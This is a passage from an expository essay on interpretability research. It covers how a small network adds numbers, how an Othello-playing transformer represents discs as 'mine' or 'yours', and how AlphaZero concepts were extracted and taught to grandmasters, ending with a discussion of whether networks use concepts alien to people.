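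Comparing a network's scores with a formula's can point to the wrong procedure, even though scores contain far more information than answers. Yip and colleagues studied networks of the pizza design, yet the clock formula accounted for 98% of the variation in their main network's scores and the pizza formula for only 86%. The units also carry a weaker wave at twice their main frequency. This wave raises the score of the right answer when the inputs are nearly opposite, a case where the pizza design is weak, and so makes the scores look like a clock's.

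To compare steps, we have to decide what counts as one step. The clock and the pizza do the same thing at the level of approximate cosets, but at the level of angles the clock adds and the pizza averages. Ayonrinde and Jaburi's definition settles this by requiring a match at every layer, so an explanation that skips a layer is less faithful than one that describes it correctly. That makes sense for a researcher who wants to alter the layer, but someone who wants to know how many frequencies a network will need for a larger modulus doesn't need that detail.

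### Understanding as compression

Ayonrinde and Jaburi also draw on the philosopher Daniel Wilkenfeld, who connects understanding with compression. In his view, a person understands a set of observations if they have a shorter description from which they could reproduce the observations or predict new ones. The rotation procedure does well by this standard, since a few frequencies and a formula replace hundreds of thousands of weights. But a shorter description is not always easier to understand, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge and the compressed endgame tables illustrate. It also matters whether one compresses the network's computation or only its answers. The shortest description of the answers, "add, and subtract 113 if necessary", doesn't describe how the network computes them.

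Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turned this idea into a measurement in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*. They measure how short a proof of a network's accuracy an explanation makes possible. Running a small network on every input proves how accurate it is, but that proof is long and requires no understanding. If an explanation shows that many inputs must come out the same way, the proof can treat them together and be shorter.

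They tried this on 151 small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. These networks give most attention to the largest number and copy it to the output. The first proof checks all of the roughly 17 million possible inputs. It takes about 140 trillion arithmetic operations and gives the true accuracy, which is 99.9% on average. A second proof uses the fact that if a network is right on certain simple inputs, it must also be right on the more complicated ones built from them. This proof takes about 34 million operations and guarantees 95% accuracy. A third uses more of the explanation and takes about 2 million operations, but it guarantees only 70%. Among proofs of similar length, the guarantee was higher for networks that the explanation fitted more closely.

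Yip and colleagues applied the same test to the rectangles. Their explanation let them put an upper limit on the calculating layer's error without running it on all 3,481 pairs of inputs. The limits they could prove were between 48% and 70%, compared with true errors of 3% to 5%. They attribute the difference to their incomplete understanding of how the network spaces its rectangles, since overlaps in one place partly make up for gaps in another.

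This measure has an advantage over asking people whether an explanation seems convincing, because a false explanation of the weights cannot support a valid proof. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), a companion to Ayonrinde and Jaburi's paper, recommends it for rewarding accuracy and simplicity together. But a weak guarantee does not show that an explanation is wrong. Gross and colleagues found that small unexplained errors in different parts of a network usually cancel, but a proof has to assume that they add up in the worst possible way, which can make the guarantee worthless. They suspect that there is often no short reason why the errors cancel. The measure also doesn't test human understanding. A computer checks the proofs, and reading a shorter one won't necessarily make a person better at predicting or repairing the network.

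### Several explanations that pass the same tests

More than one explanation of the same network can pass demanding tests. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) trained a tiny network to compute "exclusive or", which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. This can be computed from simpler logical steps in several ways. One way is to check that at least one input is 1 and that they are not both 1. Another is to check whether only the first is 1, then whether only the second is 1, and accept either. The network had only two inner layers of three units each, so the researchers could list its possible explanations and test each one.

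The researchers found 85 circuits that gave the right answer on their own. On average, each had about 536 consistent interpretations as logical steps. They then took two candidate procedures and looked for places in the network where each might be carried out. Both procedures could be matched to groups of units so that altering the units always had the effect the procedure predicted, and there were 159 such matches in all. With five units per layer instead of two, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Choosing the simplest explanation still left more than one.

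*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows how this can happen with a network of two inner units. Both units copy the input, and the output is 1 if either unit is 1. Each unit is enough on its own, so one researcher may report the first as the mechanism and another the second, as Lazebnik's two laboratories did with the radio's aerials. A better experiment shows that both accounts are incomplete. With the input at 0, setting either unit to 1 changes the output, so an account that leaves out either unit makes a false prediction.

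Méloux and colleagues suggest a stricter standard, under which an explanation must account for every part of the network or give a causal reason for leaving it out. They also consider a pragmatic reply, that several explanations do no harm if each lets people predict and control the network. Physicists use two formulations of classical mechanics that appear to describe different things but make the same predictions. Quine's linguist could likewise accept two translations of "gavagai". But rival explanations of a network are harmless only if they predict the same result for every change someone might want to make. Otherwise, someone repairing the network may rely on the wrong explanation and alter a unit that does nothing.

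Some circuits that look like rival explanations may not conflict. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) found that varying the inputs can lead researchers to circuits with different parts that carry out the same computation. *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), however, varied seven choices that an analyst could reasonably make either way and found that the resulting circuits were not interchangeable. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (2026) found that, in real models, alternative circuits were common when the model's confidence in its answer was low and less common when it was high.

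The adding network probably has fewer rival explanations than the tiny logic network. Its explanation has to fit 12,769 pairs of inputs instead of four, and the researchers tested it by replacing most of the units at once rather than by finding a small part that worked alone. Méloux and colleagues also found fewer explanations when they trained one network on several logical tasks, though going beyond four tasks didn't reduce the number further. Still, the clock and the pizza were rival explanations, and researchers didn't rule out the clock until they examined the step where the two differ. They could settle that disagreement because they had two specific proposals to compare, but no test can rule out a rival that nobody has thought of.

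### Is this procedure alien?

People do not normally add by comparing cosines, and nobody programmed the network to do it. But anyone who can read a clock can follow the basic idea, and sixteenth-century astronomers used closely related formulas to multiply large numbers. The procedure is foreign in the way an unfamiliar method of long division is, and a teacher could explain it in an afternoon.

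People can understand this procedure but cannot practically carry it out, so in Michie's terms it lies outside the human window. For each sum, a person would have to work out up to 565 cosines, five for each of the 113 candidate answers, whereas ordinary addition takes a few seconds. The procedure suits a network because a network multiplies and adds thousands of numbers at once and has no built-in way to carry a 1.

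The approximate coset comes closest to a machine concept. Mathematicians had a word for exact cosets, but apparently none for the looser groups that the units pick out until McCracken and colleagues coined one. This is a small success for what Cappelen and Dever call integration, because a reader who has learned the term can work out the group for any frequency with pencil and paper.

The researchers found the procedure partly because they already had the right tools. Fourier analysis, the standard way to break a signal into waves, is about two hundred years old, and the weights would have looked like noise to someone who had never heard of it. The researchers also knew exactly what the network was supposed to compute and could check their account against every possible input. Even so, Nanda and colleagues report that the analysis took a lot of manual work, and they doubted that it would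 scale to larger models without automation. A language model that adds ordinary numbers also does thousands of other tasks, and nobody can list all its possible inputs.

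## An Othello network that sees "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white

The researchers who worked out how the adding network adds already knew about waves. A network trained on the board game Othello was harder to interpret because the first people to look inside it searched for black and white discs, while the network classified discs as "mine" or "yours".

### A network that never saw a board

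Othello players take turns placing black and white discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap a straight line of the opponent's discs between itself and another disc of the player's color. The player then turns the trapped discs over, so one move can change squares several places away.

In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained a small transformer to predict each next move in 20 million Othello games. The games consisted of random legal moves, written as lists such as "C5, E6, F4". Nobody gave the network the rules, a picture of the board or any hint that C4 is next to C5. On new games, its first choice was illegal only 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Memory alone cannot explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed every game that opened on C5, about a quarter of all possible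 games, from the training data.

Li and colleagues suspected that the network was keeping track of the board, so they trained probes to classify each square as empty, black or white from the network's activations. They began with linear probes, which multiply each activation by a weight and add up the results. Even in the best layer, these misclassified 20.4% of squares, not much better than the 26.7% for an untrained network. A more complex probe, with an extra layer of units, misclassified only 1.7%. The same kind of probe misclassified 25.4% in an untrained network, so its low error clearly depended on the network's training.

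To find out whether the network used this information, the researchers gradually adjusted its activations until the probe's output for one square changed. They then compared the network's top choices with the legal moves on the altered board. The adjustment reduced the average number of errors per position, counting both illegal moves and missed legal ones, from 2.68 to 0.12. The method worked even for boards that no legal game can produce, where errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06.

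### One square, two moves

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda thought the complex probe might be working out part of the board itself instead of just reading it. By contrast, the network's next layer can directly use anything a linear probe can read, because its units also start by multiplying and adding. Chris Olah, a pioneer of this kind of research, predicted that the network had a simpler, linear representation underneath, while Martin Wattenberg, one of Li's co-authors, thought the representation really was non-linear.

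Nanda found the answer by looking at individual units. Some were active on every other move. One of them seemed to respond to a white disc on one square and a black disc on another when it was Black's turn, and to the opposite colors when it was White's. This makes more sense if the unit detects an opponent's disc next to one of the player's own than if it detects black and white. The player can legally move to an empty square at the other end of such a line.

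Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, therefore trained linear probes to classify each square as empty, "mine" or "yours", where "mine" means that the disc belongs to the player about to move. In the best layer, these probes classified 99.6% of squares correctly. In the same tests, linear probes for black and white reached 75.0% and nonlinear ones 98.7%. Knowing which squares are occupied and guessing the colors at random would give about 74%, because slightly under half the squares are empty on average over a game.

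The first moves of a game show why the colors were so hard to read. At the start, D5 and E4 are white, and D4 and E5 are black. Black plays C5, which turns D5 black. It is now White's turn, so D5 is "yours". If White replies E6, D5 stays black but becomes "mine" because it is Black's turn again. If White replies C6 instead, D5 turns white and remains "yours".

Let *m* be 1 if the disc on D5 belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it does not. Let *t* be 1 on Black's turn and −1 on White's.

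| Moves so far | Disc on D5 | Next to move | *t* | *m* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| C5 | Black | White | −1 | −1 |
| C5, E6 | Black | Black | 1 | 1 |
| C5, C6 | White | Black | 1 | −1 |
| C5, C6, F4 | White | White | −1 | 1 |

A linear probe for "mine" only has to read *m*, but one for "black" needs a score *am* + *bt* + *c* that is positive in the first two rows and negative in the last two. No choice of weights works, because the first two scores add up to 2*c* and so do the last two, so 2*c* would have to be both positive and negative. The disc is black when *m* and *t* match, and a probe needs an extra layer to check that. Nanda suspects that Li's complex probe had learned to do this.

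Changing the network's moves also became simpler. At every layer, Nanda and colleagues added a fixed set of numbers, the direction their probe had found for "mine", "yours" or "empty", rather than adjusting the activations little by little as the older method did. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced errors from 2.72 to 0.10 per position. Erasing a disc reduced them from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method.

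### Finding only what one asks about

A probe can only test for distinctions that a researcher knows how to label. Li and colleagues labeled every square correctly, and they were right that the network's representation of black and white was non-linear. But their conclusion was misleading about the network, which represented "mine" and "yours" linearly. Nanda and colleagues describe the danger as "projecting our preconceptions". They imagine a network that calculates gravity and has a unit whose activation is the square of the distance between two objects. Someone looking for distance would call this representation non-linear, but Newton's law uses the squared distance, which the unit represents linearly.

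Quine's linguist could not choose between "rabbit" and "rabbit stage" as translations, because both predict the same behavior. With the Othello network, an experiment can distinguish "black" and "white" from "mine" and "yours". Adding the same direction to the network's activations makes it treat a disc as black on Black's turn and as white on White's turn. A fixed direction for "black" would have the same effect on every turn.

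"Mine" and "yours" are familiar concepts, even though Nanda called this kind of research "alien neuroscience". They suit the game better than colors do, since the rules are the same for both players and the network can use one set of units for both. The researchers missed them because they thought of the board as a spectator would. A concept that people have no word for would be harder to find, because nobody could label examples of it. A probe for the nearest human concept might score 75%, and the researcher could easily conclude that the network had learned that concept badly. Nanda avoided this mistake by investigating units that behaved strangely rather than trying more labels.

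Even the "mine" and "yours" description may not be the best one. Separate probes for "D5 is mine" and "E5 is mine" treat these as unrelated facts. *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) instead treats square and owner as two concepts that the network combines.

### Information a network has and information it uses

A linear probe can succeed even where nothing has been learned. In *Is a Linear Probe Evidence of a Linear Representation?*, Kutluozen, Internò and Klindt (2026) passed pairs of numbers through an untrained network with random weights. Once the network had about 100 units, a linear probe could recover both numbers almost perfectly. The researchers then did the reverse, predicting the activations from the two numbers. The numbers accounted for about 20% of the variation in activations in a large untrained network, but 99% in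 a network trained, with a penalty on large weights, to report the two numbers. A high probe score may therefore reflect only the number of activations available to the probe.

The Othello results do not have this problem, because the same probes did badly on an untrained network. The interventions also show that the board information affects the network's choices, but not that every choice depends on it. From about the thirtieth move on, Nanda and colleagues often found that the correct moves appeared in an earlier layer than the correct board, which would not happen if the network worked out the board first and the legal moves afterwards. This was still true when they checked only the squares that made each move legal.

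Late in a game most empty squares are legal moves, so the network may be able to find legal moves from little more than which squares are empty. Yet altering the board information changed its choices in this phase, reducing errors from 1.99 to 0.11. Nanda and colleagues suggest that the network has several ways of finding legal moves and uses more than one at once.

### A thousand small rules

A person following an Othello game updates the previous board after each move. The network has only eight layers, too few to do this for a game that can last 60 moves, so it has to compute each board from the list of moves in a few steps.

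Lin, Schonbrun and colleagues (2024), in *OthelloGPT learned a bag of heuristics*, examined how it does so. They found a unit that pushes the network toward treating B4, C4 and D4 as "yours" when B4 and C4 are occupied and a player has just moved to A4. This rule is usually right, because a player who moves to A4 has often just captured the discs on B4 and C4 by trapping them against one on D4. But the player may have captured in a different direction, and then the rule can be wrong and other units have to correct it. The rule applies only to these squares, and the network has no general rule for trapping discs that it uses all over the board.

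The network seems to choose moves in much the same way. There are 1,036 patterns of discs that can make a move legal, about 15 to 18 for each square. For three-quarters of these patterns, Lin and colleagues found a unit that responded almost only when that pattern, or another that allowed the same move, was present. Other units responded to the number of moves played so far, which helps because edge squares are rarely legal early on. Removing the pattern units in the middle layers lowered the probability of the relevant move by only 1.5% on average, so no single one matters much. Lin and colleagues concluded that the network probably relies on a large collection of local rules, though they could not rule out that it also uses a compact general method.

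One reader of their report suggested that such a collection may be close to the best that a network of this design can do. A person can read many of its rules one by one, but could not keep them all in mind during a game. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) fits a decision tree to each unit, much as Quinlan's program did for chess endings, and can then list the units that respond to a given rule.

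### Does the network have a model of the game?

Researchers often call the board inside the network a "world model", but they disagree about whether the term fits. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, point out that legal moves are weak evidence of a world model. In a game where players drop discs into seven columns, each with room for 1,000, a program that picks columns at random and has no information about the board will make a legal move more than 99% of the time, because columns are rarely full.

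They proposed two stricter tests. If two openings lead to the same board, the network should allow the same continuations after both. If they lead to different boards, it should identify the continuations that are legal on one but not the other. Li and colleagues had trained a second network on about 112,000 games by tournament players, and it failed both tests. It treated most pairs of openings that led to the same board as leading to different boards, and it soon made errors when the researchers replaced some of its moves with other legal moves. The network trained on random games did well on both tests and played almost perfectly after such changes. Random games contain many positions that good players would avoid, which may be why a network learns more about the rules from them.

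Such failures can be serious even when a probe gives good results. Vafa and colleagues also trained networks on directions for taxi rides in Manhattan. A probe could read the taxi's current intersection from one of these networks 91% of the time, and 99% of the network's routes were valid. When the researchers forced a detour at 1% of the turns, only about two-thirds of the routes were valid.

Passing these tests may still not be enough. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) gave Othello networks small new tasks in which the right answer depended only on the board. A network that relies on the board should give the same answer whenever two games reach the same board. A transformer already trained on Othello scored 0.70 out of 1 on this measure, no better than an untrained one. It scored 0.62 at giving different answers for different boards, below the untrained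 one's 0.84. It tended to confuse boards that allowed the same moves, as if it had kept only the information about the board that it needed to find those moves.

The best evidence on the other side still comes from boards that no legal game can reach. A network that had learned only which moves tend to follow which would not be expected to pick legal moves on such a board, yet Li's network did so after a single square was changed in its internal representation. Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) report in *MetaOthello* that the representation does not depend on one set of rules. They trained single networks on two versions of the game, such as one where players flip trapped discs and one where they remove them. Directions that a probe had found for one version could be used to alter the board in the other almost as well as the other version's own directions. In another experiment, the second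 version had the same rules but scrambled names for the squares. The two sets of directions looked unrelated at first, but after a single rotation their similarity was 0.98, compared with 0.68 for random directions. Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven different language models on Othello and found that they learned similar features of the board.

Part of the disagreement is over what "world model" means. Chawla and colleagues count any internal representation from which the game state can be reconstructed, and the network clearly has one. Vafa and colleagues expect a world model to guide what a network learns next, and their network did badly by that standard. The local rules don't count against the network having an internal board, because in Marr's terms the board is a representation and the rules are part of the algorithm that produces and uses it. Even if each rule is unreliable, hundreds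 of them together can produce a board that is nearly always correct.

It is unclear how reliable these networks' internal boards are. *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026) tested 24 networks trained on chess games by having them play against programs that chose legal moves meant to provoke an illegal reply. For most of the networks, at least one of these programs succeeded nearly every time. For Othello, *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) added up the probability that the network trained on random games gave to all illegal moves, rather than checking only its first choice. The total stayed low for most of the game but reached 7.1% by the 58th move.

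Someone who knows that the network tracks the board can predict nearly all its choices and change them at will. But this account implies that the network should never choose an illegal move, so it cannot explain the illegal moves the network does choose. Predicting or fixing them would probably require knowing which local rules failed and why the other rules did not correct the errors.

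## AlphaZero's chess ideas, taught to four grandmasters

The ideas of "mine" and "yours" were hard to find inside the Othello network, even though every human player already had them. A network that plays better than any human might use ideas that no human has. Researchers at Google DeepMind and their colleagues looked for such ideas in the company's chess program, AlphaZero, and tried to teach them to some of the world's best players.

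### How AlphaZero learned chess and how it chooses

AlphaZero started with the rules of chess and a neural network with random weights, and its training used no human games. For each position, the network produces a probability for each move and an estimate of the game's outcome, from −1 to 1. Monte Carlo tree search then explores possible continuations. It runs the network on the positions it reaches and uses the results to select which lines to search further.

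Suppose the network gives a capture a probability of 60% and a quiet king move 5%. The search tries the capture first, but after two good replies the estimated outcome drops. The search then tries the king move, and the estimate stays high. AlphaZero may therefore play the king move, although the network alone would have chosen the capture.

AlphaZero trains by playing against itself. The network's probabilities shift toward those the search produced, and its estimate of the outcome shifts toward the actual result. A better network improves the search, which gives the network better examples to learn from. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) ran this process for a million training steps, and an updated network took over the games every thousand steps.

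An explanation of AlphaZero's moves has to cover both the search and the network. Anyone can print out the lines the search examined, but the network determines which lines those are and rates the positions they end in.

### Human concepts in a network that never saw a human game

McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, studied AlphaZero's network without its search. They took human concepts from Stockfish 8, a chess engine with a hand-written formula for judging positions, and added 116 of their own, such as whether a player still has both bishops. They then trained linear probes to read each concept from every layer, at many stages of the network's training.

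Most concepts were hard to read until about 32,000 training steps, when the probes' scores rose sharply. At first, the number and value of the pieces best predicted the network's estimate of the outcome. King safety, threats and mobility became important predictors later. By 128,000 steps, the network's estimates implied relative values for pawns, knights, bishops, rooks and queens that were close to those in chess books. Kramnik, who had not seen these results, noticed a similar order when he compared games between versions of AlphaZero from different stages of training. The version from 32,000 steps beat the one from 16,000 in all 100 games, mainly because it evaluated the pieces better, and the next version evaluated king safety better.

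Even where a probe did well, the network's concept sometimes differed slightly from the human one. The probe's estimate of Stockfish's overall score was far too favorable to White in 12 test positions, all of which allowed White to capture Black's queen. Stockfish's formula can ignore such a capture because Stockfish's search will find it, but AlphaZero's network seems to look slightly ahead.

For most concepts, the probes' scores stopped improving about halfway through the network's 20 main layers, and McGrath and colleagues could not explain most of the patterns they found in the later layers. Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues reported a similar result in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* for a transformer that plays at grandmaster level without search. Their probes recognized six human concepts with up to 85% accuracy in early layers but only 50–65% in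 deep ones, and guessing would score 50%. They concluded that the deep layers "drift toward alien representations". But those layers may instead drop information the network no longer needs to choose a move, or store it in a form the probes cannot read, as the Othello network did with the colors of the discs.

### Finding a concept without a label

In *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) looked for concepts that nobody could label. They collected positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one somewhat stronger than the other, disagreed about the best move. Whatever AlphaZero had learned between the two versions was likely to be difficult.

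For each position, the researchers compared the line of play that the search preferred with lines that it had rated lower. They assumed that the preferred line contained more of some concept, and that a weighted sum of the activations in one layer measures how much of the concept is present. The list of weights is a direction, like the directions for "mine" and "yours". To find it, they solved this problem:

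minimize |*v*₁| + |*v*₂| + … + |*v*ₙ|, subject to *v* · *z*ₜ⁺ ≥ *v* · *z*ₜ⁻ at every step *t*.

Here *v* is the list of weights, *z*ₜ⁺ and *z*ₜ⁻ are the activations after *t* moves of the better and the worse line, and the dot means multiplying each activation by its weight and adding up the results. If AlphaZero chose the line to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Finding the weights is a convex optimization problem, so a computer cannot get stuck on a solution that is better than similar ones but not the best overall.

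Suppose a layer had only two units. On the better line, their activations are 3 and 1 after the first move, then 4 and 2 after the second. On the worse line, they are 1 and 1, then 2 and 5. Only the first unit is higher on the better line after both moves, so the solution uses only that unit. The inequality as written also allows all the weights to be zero, so in practice the better line presumably has to score higher by some minimum amount. One of the layers that Schut and colleagues used has 16,384 activations, and many directions could satisfy the comparisons from one position. Minimizing the total size of the weights favors a direction that involves few units.

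Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) had tested the method on known concepts in an earlier version of the paper, *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*. For strategic themes from a standard set of chess puzzles, the directions gave the right order for about 92% of new comparisons. Strengthening a theme's direction in the activations also made the network better at puzzles on that theme, which is evidence that the network uses these directions. But chess players had already named these themes, so the experiment does not show that the network uses the directions for the new concepts.

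### Two filters

Many of the directions were useless because they fitted only one position or captured something players already knew. The first filter kept those that could help another network learn. For each direction, the researchers collected other positions where it separated the better line from a worse one, and called these prototypes. They trained a student network on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. The student was an earlier version of AlphaZero that, before this training, agreed with the final version on the best move in fewer than 20% of the test prototypes.

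Schut and colleagues compared this student with one trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games, since any lessons from a stronger player might help. The student trained on prototypes improved more, even on random positions, so some of what it learned applied beyond the concept. This stage eliminated 97.6% of the candidate concepts. They attribute that figure to the requirement that the student know little about the concept at the start, so it does not mean that 97.6% of AlphaZero's concepts are unteachable.

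The second filter was for novelty. The researchers ran 17,184 positions from AlphaZero's games through its network, and the same number from grandmasters' games. From each set of activations they extracted a list of basic patterns, ordered by importance. They then tried to rebuild each concept's direction by adding together the first *k* patterns from one list or the other:

novelty = error with *k* human-game patterns − error with *k* AlphaZero-game patterns.

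A concept passed only if this was positive for every *k* they tried. The filter eliminated 27.1% of the remaining concepts. The filter measures what happens in games, which is only a rough guide to what players know, because a grandmaster may understand an idea but rarely get the chance to use it.

### The test with the grandmasters

The four participants were current or former world champions. In the first phase, each tried to solve four puzzles for each of three or four concepts. In the second, they saw the same puzzles with the lines AlphaZero had calculated. In the third, they tried new puzzles on the same concepts. Nobody told them which concept a puzzle belonged to or described any concept in words. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's move.

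| Grandmaster | Solved before seeing AlphaZero's lines | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Together the four grandmasters solved 25% of the puzzles before the lesson and 47% after it. Scores rose for 8 of the 13 concepts, stayed the same for 3 and fell for 2. If rises and falls were equally likely, a split at least as uneven as 8 to 2 would happen about one time in nine. Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, and call this statistically significant. But the rises and falls they report imply a standard error of at least 0.3, so the evidence is weaker than they claim. They describe the study as a proof of concept and recommend a larger one.

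The researchers also describe no control group. They had compared the network students with students trained on random positions, but no grandmaster studied random AlphaZero games or took the second test without a lesson. They assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which made it less likely that the second test was easier, but with so few puzzles it could still have been. They acknowledge that the lesson may simply have prompted the players to look for strange moves, but think this less likely with players who do so routinely. The scoring may also have missed some learning, because in the second test grandmasters often mentioned AlphaZero's move in their notes and then played something else.

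### A bishop that goes to g5 first

In one puzzle, White has to choose a ninth move. The grandmaster moved a bishop to e3, following the usual advice to bring out the pieces and control the center. AlphaZero moved the bishop further along the same diagonal, to g5. If Black drives it away by advancing a pawn to h6, the bishop goes back to e3. The position is then the same as after the grandmaster's move, except that Black's pawn is on h6 instead of h7.

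In one of the lines that follow, White's queen captures a pawn on d4, and Black moves a knight to g4, which opens an attack on the queen. White takes the knight anyway, giving up the queen (nine points) for a knight and a bishop (six points together). White is better if Black's h-pawn is on h6, because Black's king is exposed, but is losing if the pawn is on h7. This explains why AlphaZero played the bishop to g5 instead of e3, and anyone can check the explanation by moving the pawn back to h7.

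In another puzzle for the same concept, White's queen makes a quiet move that prepares to push a pawn away from White's king. The grandmaster, who had wanted to attack on the other side of the board, called the plan "not natural". This grandmaster solved none of the concept's four puzzles before the lesson and two of four afterwards. In one of the two, White's bishop forced a black rook onto a worse square before White started play elsewhere. In the other, Black's bishop moved to prevent a pawn advance.

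Schut and colleagues suggest that the concept behind these four moves involves using tactics against the opponent's weaknesses to achieve long-term and preventive goals, often by improving the placement of the pieces. That description would fit many strong moves, and the researchers admit that it may not be clear what makes the examples a single concept for AlphaZero.

The lesson could fail, as it did with a different concept, giving up a pawn to gain space. Before the lesson, the grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the puzzles. Afterwards, in a new puzzle, they considered its move, a pawn advance to a4, but rejected it because Black could move a rook to try to keep the extra pawn. AlphaZero keeps advancing the pawn because it rates the rook as badly placed and White's extra space as worth more than the missing pawn.

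### The machine's concept or a human substitute

The grandmasters could have chosen AlphaZero's moves without learning its concepts. The grandmaster who saw the bishop puzzle praised the move to g5 because the pawn on h6 weakened one of Black's plans and gave White a target for a later pawn advance. The researchers thought the queen sacrifice was the novel part. Both explanations lead to the same move, and the score depends only on the move.

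*Because we have LLMs, we Can and Should Pursue Agentic Interpretability* (2025) proposes a more direct test, in which people predict the value of a machine concept for new examples. A grandmaster could predict which of two lines of play scores higher on AlphaZero's direction. Pairs would be most useful where a human rule, such as "provoke a weakness before retreating", gives a different answer from the direction.

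Schut and colleagues suspect that AlphaZero differs from people mainly in when it applies ideas. It gives less weight to the value of the pieces and switches more readily from one side of the board to the other. If so, the grandmasters learned unfamiliar combinations of familiar concepts. Those combinations would still be useful to a chess player, like one of Cappelen and Dever's bridges. But someone predicting AlphaZero's moves in positions unlike the puzzles would need to know how reliably they can stand in for AlphaZero's own concepts.

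In the study, a few patterns that researchers found without labels in a superhuman network probably helped elite players choose the network's moves more often. This does not meet Michie's ultra-strong standard, because the players studied only solved examples, without explanations.

The study also cannot show that everything in AlphaZero is teachable, because the researchers had already discarded any concept that failed to help another network. They looked only for concepts that a weighted sum can measure, and they tested the people most likely to learn them. The other network was an earlier version of AlphaZero, so whether it learned a concept is uncertain evidence of whether people can. It may easily learn a concept that is beyond any grandmaster, or fail to learn one that is easy to explain in words.

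### The conjecture that people can understand everything important

Ayonrinde and Jaburi draw two overlapping circles, one for the concepts a machine uses and one for those people have. The overlap contains shared concepts, such as the value of a rook. The rest of the machine's circle contains machine concepts, including a region of alien concepts that people could not learn however they were taught. They argue that if the alien region is large or important, attempts to explain networks may fail however good the methods become.

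Ayonrinde and Jaburi call their conjecture the Principle of Explanatory Optimism. The strong version is that people can understand everything important for the behavior of an intelligence within "some explanatory complexity class", given enough time, good explanations and aids such as external memory. The weak version replaces "everything" with "most". Ayonrinde and Jaburi offer no arguments for either version, and ask other researchers to make them precise and then prove or refute them.

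The strong version is hard to refute because nobody has said which systems belong to the class, so a defender could respond to any counterexample by saying that the system is outside it. The weak version could be true and still leave out whatever makes a system superhuman.

Any general-purpose computer can simulate any other if it has enough time and memory, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi hope that something similar is true of explanation. But a person with enough paper could carry out every step of AlphaZero's calculation and still understand its moves no better than Berliner understood those of the endgame table.

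A better reason comes from AlphaZero itself, which learned roughly the conventional values of the pieces without seeing a human game, presumably because those values help any player win. People and machines that face the same problem may often end up with the same concepts. Language models may also share our concepts because they learn mostly from text that people wrote.

Some concepts may also look alien only because researchers have divided the network badly. In *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026) propose rewriting a network into simpler parts that together compute the same thing. In their example, a model identifies animals and their colors, and two of its mechanisms look tangled in the original layout but separate cleanly in a new one. They acknowledge that how simple an explanation is still depends on the interpreter. Some networks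 may also have no version that people would find simple.

The main reason for doubt is that researchers have mostly looked for concepts they already know. Networks could group their inputs in an enormous number of ways, yet researchers keep finding familiar concepts. In *Xeno-Interpretability*, Pierucci, Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues (2026) compare this to the physicist Enrico Fermi's question about why nobody has seen any aliens. They suggest that one reason is that researchers usually judge a method by whether people can name what it finds, even when the method needs no human labels. *Understanding AI from the Inside* also describes the search for important concepts outside human categories as underexplored.

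Pierucci and colleagues also make a counting argument. Ten units that are each on or off have 1,024 possible states, and there are 2¹⁰²⁴, or about 10³⁰⁸, possible groups of those states. Most of these groups have no description much shorter than a list of their members. If activations could take infinitely many values, some groups would have no finite description at all. But almost all of these groups are arbitrary and useless to a network. The argument shows that concepts people could never describe are possible, and Pierucci and colleagues accept that only experiments can show whether a trained network uses any.

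They suggest looking for a representation that researchers can reliably locate and alter to change the network's behavior, but for which every proposed human description fails or keeps changing. Researchers could then predict and control some of the network's behavior without being able to say what the representation means. But this would show only that nobody has understood it yet. Neither failed nor successful lessons can prove whether any concepts are alien.

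### Do different networks learn the same representations?

In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed that, as models become more capable, networks with different designs and training data are converging on the same way of representing the world. They called this the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, after Plato's view that appearances reflect a deeper reality. Such convergence would suggest that the world largely determines the representation, so people, who live in the same world, might share it.

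One test gives photographs to a vision model and the matching captions to a language model. For each photograph, researchers find the photographs with the closest activations, then check whether the language model also places their captions close together. The overlap tended to be larger for more capable models.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) found that larger models can look more alike by accident. Some similarity measures rise with the number of activations even when two models have nothing in common. Researchers also tend to compare every layer of one model with every layer of the other and report the best match, so two 20-layer models give 400 chances of a lucky match and two 40-layer models give 1,600.

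To correct for this, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the captions so they no longer matched the photographs, measured the similarity again, and used the shuffled scores as the baseline. Against that baseline, the trend toward overall similarity largely disappeared. The models still matched on which items are close to each other, but not on how far apart they are.

That correction may have been too strong. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, show that correcting the best match over all layers can remove a real trend. When they instead compared language models of different sizes at a fixed layer, the trend in overall similarity kept its direction after correction. They conclude the question is still open.

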